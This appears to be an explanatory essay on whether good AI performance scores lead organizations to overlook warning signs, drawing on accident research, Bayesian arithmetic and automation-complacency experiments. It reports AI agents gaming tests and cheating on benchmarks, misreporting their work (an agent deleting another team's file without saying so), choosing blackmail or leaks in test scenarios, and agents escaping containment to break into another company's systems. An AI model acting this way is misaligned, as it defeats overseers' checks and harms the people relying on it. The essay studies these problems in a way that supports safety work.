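# Strong task performance and overlooked warning signs in AI systems

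## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Organizations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly judge them by a few measures of success. A hospital looks at a diagnostic model's accuracy, a trading firm at a program's profit, and a video platform at how long its recommendations keep people watching. A recurring claim in AI safety is that good results on such measures make people discount signs that a system is going wrong. The claim draws on older research into accidents in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power, and on psychology experiments about how people judge machines and each other. It is hard to test because organizations ignore warnings for many reasons, and an ignored warning does not by itself show whether good results contributed.

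In a hypothetical case, an insurer lets an AI system settle household claims. Each month senior adjusters decide a sample of claims again by hand, and the system's payouts match theirs 97 percent of the time. The average claim now closes in two days, down from nine. Then a reviewer reads 400 of the system's written decisions and finds eleven that cite a photograph the customer never sent. All eleven payouts look about right. The reviewer reports this in a memo, but the head of claims replies that a system with 97 percent agreement can't have much of an evidence problem, and closes the matter.

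The 97 percent and the two days describe the system's *task performance*, which is how well it does on the measures the insurer mainly uses to judge it. The nonexistent photographs are an *anomaly*, meaning behavior that departs from what the system's designers or users expected or intended, whether or not it has done harm. A *warning sign* is an anomaly that someone in the organization could have known about before the harm and that made a serious fault more likely. If the system turns out to write its reasons without opening the attachments, and a fraud ring discovers this in the spring, the memo described a warning sign. If it turns out instead that a clerk filed the photographs under the wrong claim number, the memo described only an anomaly.

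*Discounting* is giving an anomaly less weight because the system performs well. The head of claims did this if they would have investigated after the same memo about a system with 80 percent agreement. That would not necessarily have been a mistake, since a good record can be a reason to worry less. But a system can score well and still have serious faults. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

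### Four routes to an unheeded sign

A sign can go unheeded in at least four ways, and each would leave a different trace.

| Route | At the insurer | What the record would hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody looks | No one reads the written decisions, because the payouts match | The anomaly sits in the system's outputs or logs, and no memo or meeting mentions it |
| Someone looks and explains it away | The head of claims puts the photographs down to a filing quirk | A report, then a closing note with a harmless explanation, often without a test behind it |
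| Someone judges it real and accepts it for the sake of results | Managers agree that the system invents evidence and keep it running because the backlog is gone | A waiver, risk register or set of minutes in which the fault and the benefit appear together |
| Someone knows, but the report never reaches a person who can act | The memo stops with a team leader who has no say over the system | Messages at a low level, nothing higher up, and executives who say truthfully that they never heard |

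Explaining away a fault and accepting it are easy to confuse in written records, because the system keeps running in both cases. The difference is whether the person who closed the matter believed the fault was real. Seese and Dióssi (2026), in *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare*, draw a related distinction for human managers who do damage. A "blind" organization fails to recognize the harm, while a "paralyzed" one recognizes it but leaves the manager in place, for instance because the ward seems unable to run without that person. They count staff silence as a failure of recognition, because the organization as a whole never learns what its members know. They present no data of their own, but for each proposition in their theory they state what finding would count against it.

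Good performance causes only some of the failures to notice or act on warning signs. Perhaps nobody looks because the insurer has only two reviewers for 40,000 claims. Even when people check less because a machine is doing the work, its record explains only part of the lapse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews studies of people monitoring machines, cites one in which participants caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. An ambiguous anomaly is easy to explain away in a poorly performing system too. Accepting a warning sign means tolerating it for the sake of results, but managers may only be hoping for those results, as when a company ships a mediocre product to meet a deadline. Reports get stuck mostly because of hierarchy, contracts and fear of the reaction, which operate whether the system scores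 well or badly. For every route, we therefore need to ask whether the same thing would have happened if the scores had been poor.

### The psychological terms

Psychologists have named two habits that could contribute to these routes. *Automation complacency* is checking a machine less because it is usually right. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice over one's own evidence, or missing problems the machine fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, gives the standard labels for the resulting mistakes, which are "commission" errors when someone follows wrong advice and "omission" errors when someone misses a problem. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI.

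The *halo effect* is letting one good quality raise one's judgment of unrelated qualities. *Is happiness for all?* notes, in discussing how coworkers see each other, that these can include qualities nobody has observed. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in failure but by chance did not. Experimenters have tested whether people treat near misses as warnings or as successes.

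None of these names is an explanation on its own. Saying that the head of claims fell for a halo effect restates the claim about discounting, which still needs to be tested.

### The matched comparison

The most direct test would randomly assign claims managers to two groups and give both the same memo about the eleven photographs. One group would learn that the system agrees with senior adjusters 97 percent of the time, and the other that it agrees 80 percent of the time. This is a *matched comparison*, in which people see the same anomaly in a high-performing and a low-performing system or person. If the first group asks for fewer investigations, the reported agreement rate caused the difference.

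Field data cannot show whether a high score itself leads people to overlook warning signs. High-scoring systems also tend to have better engineers, more money at stake and more senior sponsors, and their odd outputs may be less harmful on average. If an observer finds that companies investigate their best systems less, they cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of these other factors. Random assignment removes these differences.

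The design can also separate the routes if experimenters ask how likely the photographs are to reflect a real fault, and then what the manager would do. If people shown a high score rate a real fault as less likely, they are explaining the anomaly away. If both groups rate it as equally likely and the high-score group still leaves the system running, that group is accepting the anomaly. To test whether people look at all, experimenters can plant the anomaly in a stream of ordinary cases and count who catches it. Reports that never arrive are the hardest to study this way, because the experiment would need a real chain of command.

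A difference between the groups shows discounting, but it takes a further argument to show that the discounting was excessive. That argument is easier to make if the score has little bearing on the chosen anomaly. Agreement on payouts, for example, is weak evidence about where the written reasons come from. Survey participants also have no bonus or deadline at stake, so I expect such experiments to understate acceptance in particular.

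Researchers have already tested outcome bias this way. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a small 1988 experiment with 692 people online. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician chose to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded, and the others read that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The gap was smaller, but still present, among people who said that outcomes should not count.

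The evidence for the halo effect is weaker. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025) showed 302 psychology students the same plagiarism case beside an attractive or an unattractive face. Ratings of guilt, seriousness and deserved punishment barely differed, and a smaller study of 42 academics found no effect either. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 270 Reddit users in which an AI assistant displayed either one function or three. Participants noticed the extra functions, but their other judgments of the assistant, including its trustworthiness, did not reliably change. Neither result refutes the claim about discounting, because the first study varied attractiveness rather than track record and nobody in the second encountered an anomaly. But they make it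 unsafe to assume that a strength in one area automatically leads to leniency in another.

### Why case histories are weaker

Most evidence about systems in actual use comes from inquiry reports, court files and companies' own accounts of what went wrong. These contain details that no experiment can match, but incidents that ended badly are more likely to be investigated. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people to judge three hospital incidents, varying only the outcome for the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at an average of 4.09 when the patient came to little or no harm and 4.73 when the patient died. They also held staff more responsible after a death. The outcome influenced experts in patient safety too, but less strongly.

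Hindsight then makes the signs look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) found that people who know how an episode ended rate that ending as more likely and change their minds about which facts were relevant. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the evidence for the general effect does not depend on that paper, but the size of the effect in any particular inquiry is hard to guess.

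The third problem is that inquiries cover only the dismissed reports that turned out to matter. Suppose insurers close 1,000 unusual reports a year after a brief look, and five of them involve a serious fault. Each of the five leads to an inquiry that finds a memo and a person who set it aside. The other 995 reports, which the insurers were right to close, never appear in print. A reader of the five inquiries cannot tell whether the insurers were careless or were sorting reports about as well as anyone could.

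A case history deserves more weight when it includes a document, written before the harm, in which someone cites the good results as a reason to set the anomaly aside. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update comes close. OpenAI released the update on the basis of good test results, although some testers felt the model was off, but it wrote the account afterwards.

### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

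The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* has shaped this debate more than any other case. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake and involved no misconduct. For years, engineers had found erosion on the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for erosion, but each time the engineers studied the damage, they believed they understood it and judged the shuttle safe to fly, and the shuttle came back. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *lessons from the challenger tragedy* that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk." On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them.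 Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because none has yet led to disaster.

Success was one of several factors in this account. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan also points to budgets, launch schedules and what she calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers knew about the erosion but relied on the project engineers' analysis of how serious it was. She adds that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, and that NASA did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The engineers therefore misjudged an ambiguous problem among many, rather than ignoring them all. Vaughan sees the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after years of flights on which foam had broken off the fuel tank. This is a second case, but not a fully independent one, because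 she worked on the staff of the board that investigated it.

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the concept to companies that let language models take consequential actions even though the models do not reliably follow instructions and attackers can plant instructions in the text the models read (a technique called prompt injection). Most of the time nothing bad happens, and companies gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time." In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that such companies treat the absence of a successful attack so far as proof that their systems are secure, which is a nearly pure case of discounting. He supports this in those passages by describing industry practice, without comparing companies or tracking changes over time. Willison shares the worry but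 notes the lack of headline-grabbing cases in which prompt injection did real economic harm.

A longer treatment, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026), compares AI companies with the organizations behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It finds four mechanisms in all of them: pressure to produce, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Only false assurance corresponds to the claim about good performance. The paper argues that developers treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. It also cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another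 company's systems. The incident shows that serious misbehavior occurs, but not that anyone had dismissed an earlier sign because the agents were scoring well.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and say that they have no "smoking gun." They write that the resignations of safety researchers and the revisions of company safety policies fit normalization, but also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose coding successive versions of those policies. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while changes that follow a competitor's moves would suggest normalization. The test is sensible, and the documents are public. But even a clear result would implicate competition more directly than it would implicate good scores.

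## When a good record is a reason to worry less about an anomaly

The head of claims who closed the memo about the photographs was partly right. If faulty systems tend to score badly, a high score makes a fault less likely, so it is worth considering. It is harder to judge whether the remaining chance of a fault is small enough to justify doing nothing. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers helps.

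### What one anomaly does to the odds

Suppose 5 percent of systems like the insurer's have a serious fault. Suppose also that reviewers who read a system's output find an anomaly like the invented photographs in 60 percent of faulty systems and 10 percent of sound ones. Among 1,000 systems, 50 are then faulty and 30 of those show the anomaly, while 950 are sound and 95 of those show it. That makes 125 systems with the anomaly, of which 30 are faulty, or 24 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

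P(fault | anomaly) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

Now suppose the system has good scores, which halve the starting chance of a fault to 2.5 percent. The same anomaly then raises the chance to about 13 percent. So even after the anomaly turns up, the good record cuts the estimated chance of a fault nearly in half.

Whether a 13 percent chance of a fault calls for action depends on what is at stake. Suppose missing a fault is 50 times as bad as having to do a review. A review is then worth doing whenever the chance of a fault is above 2 percent, and both 24 and 13 percent are far above that. To justify closing the memo, the score would have had to cut the starting chance from 5 percent to about a third of 1 percent. That would require good scores to be about 15 times as common among sound systems as among faulty ones.

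The good score can still change the decision when reviewers look and find no anomaly. The chance of a fault then drops to 2.3 percent for a system with no known record, which is just above the threshold, and to 1.1 percent for one with good scores, which is below it. With these numbers, the insurer can reasonably skip a full review of a high-scoring system until an anomaly turns up, and should then review it in full.

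The 2 percent threshold assumes that a review always finds the fault and that finding it prevents the whole loss. If a review finds only half of all faults, the threshold doubles to 4 percent, and the insurer should still review both systems. If it finds one in ten, the threshold is 20 percent, and the insurer should review the system with no known record (24 percent) but not the one with good scores (13 percent). A missed fault that cost only 5 units would have the same effect. So good scores can justify skipping a review when reviews are weak or the harm is small. When reviews are weak, though, improving them may be worth more than skipping them.

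The 10 percent figure for sound systems also matters a great deal. If sound systems produced such oddities as often as faulty ones, the memo would not change the chance of a fault. NASA's engineers were closer to that situation than the insurer is, because anomalies were routine on the shuttle.

### When the fault produces the score

The halving depended on faulty systems scoring worse than sound ones, but some faults raise the score. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that a badly designed task can lead a model to an unintended solution that still earns a high reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

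Suppose that 80 percent of faulty systems get high scores and only 40 percent of sound ones do. Of the 50 faulty systems, 40 score high, and 24 of those also show the anomaly. Of the 950 sound systems, 380 score high, and 38 of those show it. In total, 62 systems have both a high score and the anomaly, and 24 of them are faulty. The chance of a fault given both is about 39 percent, well above the 24 percent for the anomaly alone.

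| What is known about scores | Chance of a fault before anyone looks for anomalies | After an anomaly | After a search that finds none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| High score, and high scores halve the chance of a fault | 2.5% | 13% | 1.1% |
| High score, and the fault tends to raise scores | 9.5% | 39% | 4.5% |

The last row treats the score and the anomaly as independent once we know whether the system is faulty. If one shortcut causes both, the anomaly will appear in more than the assumed 60 percent of faulty high scorers, and the true figure will be higher than 39 percent.

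Whether a high score is a reason to worry less about an anomaly therefore depends on how the system earned it. Suppose most of the insurer's claim forms include a contractor's estimate, and senior adjusters usually pay it. A system that copies the estimate without opening the attachments will match the adjusters very often, perhaps more often than a system that studies the photographs and sometimes disagrees with the contractor. It will also have to make up its reasons. The 97 percent score and the references to nonexistent photographs would then come from the same fault, and the head of claims would have dismissed one effect of that fault because of another. If the adjusters instead ignore the estimates and work from the photographs, a system that copied estimates would do badly, so a score of 97 percent would be real evidence against this fault.

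Cheating accounts for a large share of the good results on at least one well-known test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports on 22 leading models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Dreadnode audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system's files. The models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times what they were with cheating excluded. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3 percent of its logs from Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis also notes that a developer had reported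 near-perfect pass rates on Cybench without auditing for cheating.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed some attempts by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

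Scores on safety tests have a similar weakness. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), an audit that included the benchmark, calculated what a model would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. It would get 0.690 on the benchmark's headline measure, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models in the audit, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. This can happen because the measure gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record.

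This evidence doesn't show that a high score is usually a bad sign. Most of these audits concern tests where the system could find the answer, and an insurer's system with no answer key to find may have few ways to cheat. But before relying on a score, a manager needs some reason to think that the fault in question would have lowered it. If nobody can give such a reason, there is a case for release conditions that the system must meet however high its score.

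### What a clean record rules out

A good record can also be an absence of failures. Suppose testers run a system 300 times and see nothing wrong. If the system failed on 1 percent of its runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and a higher failure rate would make that even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. After n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

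If customers use the system 100,000 times a day, a failure rate of one percent would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to show which. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300,000 clean runs. Small samples of output have the same problem. The insurer's reviewer found eleven bad decisions in 400, or 2.75 percent. At that rate, a reviewer who read only 50 decisions would have found none about a quarter of the time.

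The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, that testers recognize failures, and that the test conditions match actual use. The last assumption is often the weakest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw the cheat had been accepted cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company could therefore collect thousands of clean runs from single agents and learn very little about how a team of them would behave. Prompt injection is a related problem, because attackers look for the inputs that testers didn't try.

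Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases with a good or bad outcome, and that 81 percent test only for risks the designers already knew about. These outcome shares are often presented as probabilities of harm, although they depend on which cases the designers chose. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. The latter were nearly three times as common in real use, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about 7 per 100,000 queries for hate and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. Similar refusal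 rates can therefore imply quite different amounts of exposure, and they do not measure how bad each failure would be.

### Whether better-scoring models misbehave less

If more capable AI models generally behaved better, a manager could reasonably start by assuming that a high-scoring model was less likely to have a fault. Researchers have compared many models to look for this pattern and found it weaker and less stable than either optimists or pessimists might expect.

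In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. This older evidence seemed to favor the optimists, but it may only mean that the benchmarks partly measure capability. Ren and colleagues used the word *safetywashing* for the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. On R-Judge, the link with capability depends heavily on the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its average accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The correlation fell to +0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly recognized a safe record.

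The main part of their audit compared capability with behavior on separate tests. They measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The initial comparisons covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One behavioral test gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Another presented 50 forbidden requests in three versions, each using a known jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals). A third measured success on 40 simulated retail tasks. In July 2026 they added newer models to the first two comparisons, for a total of 41 models from 12 developers.

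The results are rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. Wang and colleagues score every test so that a higher number is better or safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved worse.

| Outcome compared with capability | 2024–25 models | With newer models added | Average within developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated | Not reported |
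| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |

More capable models tended to succeed at more tasks. On blackmail and leaks, they did somewhat worse in the first group, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09, and the link weakened when newer models were added. On jailbreaks, more capable models did modestly better in the larger group, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. A high capability score is therefore perhaps a small reason for a manager to worry less about jailbreaks, but not a good reason to worry less about blackmail or leaks.

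The within-developer averages hide large differences between developers. Among the five Anthropic models and the eight from OpenAI, the more capable ones were safer on both tests, with correlations between +0.59 and +0.71. Among four Mistral models, the order was exactly reversed for avoiding blackmail or leaks (a correlation of −1.00), though with so few models that can easily happen by chance. Still, models with similar capability scores behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99 percent of its decisions, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 19 percent. Knowing who built a model seems more useful here than knowing its score, although the audit cannot show which of the developers' practices made the difference.

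All these figures should be treated as rough, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on set questions, not the ability to carry out long tasks, and because the scenarios were fictional. Small samples can also mislead. In the audit, an early comparison of seven models seemed to show a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

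Other findings from 2026 are just as mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make the cheating harder to spot even if it became rarer. AISI ran cybersecurity tests on several leading models and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each were 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so the three successive models show no clear improvement or decline. METR, which evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had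 tested before, Forkast reports. AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models and not only to raw capability.

The newest figures, which cover the current generation of models, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, reporting the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for 20 models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

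The rates below come from Gray Swan, except those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
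| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the first seven places, but this is only weak evidence that better models cheat less. Testing that idea would require a capability score for each model on a common scale, such as the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which combines tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. Even with those scores, eight models from four developers would prove little, because seven models were enough to produce a false pattern in the July audit. The developers with the lowest rates may instead have worked harder on this problem. The developer alone doesn't explain the rates either, since Google DeepMind's models range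 from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

The rates probably also depend on how the tasks are worded. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a test of older models, found that small changes to the instructions could change the results considerably, and the Dreadnode experiment suggests the same. At 100,000 uses a day, even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 800 cheats, if those uses tempted the model to cheat as often as the test scenarios did.

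### When workers overrate the system

These calculations assume that someone is still looking for anomalies. In the earlier example, good scores and a search that found nothing lowered the chance of a fault to 1.1 percent, low enough to skip a full review. Suppose the good scores also lead reviewers to trust the system and read so little that they catch only a tenth of the anomalies they would otherwise have caught. Finding nothing then loses most of its value as evidence, and the chance of a fault is about 2.4 percent, which is above the threshold for a full review.

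*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, August 2026) mathematically models a related problem, when a better AI system makes a team of human and machine perform worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had earlier modeled how a better system can reduce the effort of the person checking it. Qi and Wang add the possibility that workers misjudge how good the system is.

In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, C, to spend on projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀, after which the AI system attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the scale of the system and α is how much its scale helps with this kind of task. The worker cannot tell in advance whether the output is right, so they spend t hours reviewing every project. If the output is wrong, they fix it with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

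R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to get the most successes, based on an estimate of α that may be too high or too low.

A worker who judges the system correctly always gains when it improves. They review a little less, finish more projects and have more successes. A worker who underrates the system also gains, but more slowly. A worker who overrates it reviews too little. If the overestimate is large enough, improving the system reduces the number of successes over some range of quality, and somewhere in that range the worker would do better with no AI.

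In a numerical example of this, the work week is 40 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and the overrating worker believes that α is three times its true value.

| Situation | Review per project | Projects per week | Successes per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| AI succeeds alone 18% of the time, and the worker knows it | 0.85 hours | 21.7 | 14.1 |
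| AI succeeds alone 18% of the time, and the worker believes 45% | 0.18 hours | 33.9 | 10.7 |
| AI succeeds alone 21% of the time, and the worker believes 50% | None | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Between the last two rows, the AI system improves, but the worker stops reviewing altogether and loses more than two successes a week. The number of finished projects still goes up, so a manager who counts them would see a steady improvement. Once the system in this example can succeed half the time by itself, skipping review becomes the right choice, and the overestimate no longer does any harm.

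The firm fares worse than the worker because it pays each time a worker uses the AI system. A worker who overrates the system takes on more projects, which increases the firm's bill. Qi and Wang prove that when a better system reduces the number of successes, it reduces the firm's profit even more steeply, as long as the worker still does some review. They suggest that the firm either charge workers part of the cost of using the system, which encourages them to take more care over each project, or correct their beliefs through training and honest reports of failure rates. Correcting beliefs always helps the firm when workers overrate the system, but it can lower profit when they slightly underrate it, because their extra caution was saving the firm money.

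How far this applies to real firms depends mostly on whether such overestimates last. Qi and Wang argue that they can, because performance varies from task to task, new models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and people often find out whether the machine was right only if they followed its advice. These arguments are reasonable, but the model assumes that the worker's belief stays fixed even after bad results. It also treats all projects as alike and assumes that a failed project does no harm beyond the lost success, so it leaves out the rare, expensive faults that make anomalies worth investigating.

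Of the four ways a warning sign can go unheeded, the model covers only the one in which nobody looks. It does not cover a manager who reads a memo and sets it aside. The model is also entirely theoretical, and the paper ends with a call for behavioral experiments on how people respond as AI systems improve.

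## Experiments on people who check accurate machines

Behavioral experiments like those Qi and Wang call for have a long history in aviation. As pilots came to supervise automated systems instead of flying by hand, psychologists began to measure how well people catch the failures of a machine that usually works. Later researchers studied the same question using résumés, fact-checking and word puzzles. Their results agree on some points, but not on whether a better machine makes people worse at catching its errors.

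### Monitoring a simulated cockpit

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulator. Participants manually kept a symbol on a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and fix it. The experimenters told all participants that the computer was not completely reliable.

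For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, the group with the changeable computer caught significantly more of the malfunctions the computer missed, and after the fourth block this group's detection rate was above 80 percent. The detection rate of the group with the steady computer stayed low. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the steady-computer group improved but still did worse than the other.

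These results are better evidence about the effect of a computer's consistency than about the effect of its accuracy. Among people with a steady computer, those whose computer caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did not do significantly worse than those whose computer caught 9. The subgroups were small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, and the experiment mentioned earlier did find one.

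*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that followed, reports two experiments with 40 people. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference. They became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. An insurer's reviewer may therefore keep catching a reliable system's errors when they have nothing else to do, but stop reading its decisions when they have a backlog.

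Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without a machine's help. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

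Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which covers the journal version of the experiment, reports these results as error rates of 41, 3 and 65 percent. It also describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. The same pilots wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

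The students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right about 94 percent of the time. Overestimating the machine, the problem in Qi and Wang's model, therefore cannot explain why they relied on it too much.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. They got about 11 more events right where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The aid would do net harm only if missing one of its failures were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That condition is easy to meet in a real cockpit, but a supervisor who looked only at the total score would miss the extra errors where the aid failed.

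### A model of the recruiter who stops reading

Skitka compared people who had a machine with people who had none, which cannot show whether people check a better machine less than a worse one. The best-known test of that question is an experiment on recruiters by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. His paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate.

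Each candidate is either good or not, and a share p of them are good. An AI system gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Among good candidates, the scores follow the probability density a·s^(a−1), and among the others they follow a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a is the system's precision. When a is 1, the scores carry no information. As a grows, the scores of good candidates gather near 1 and those of the others near 0. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

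P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1))

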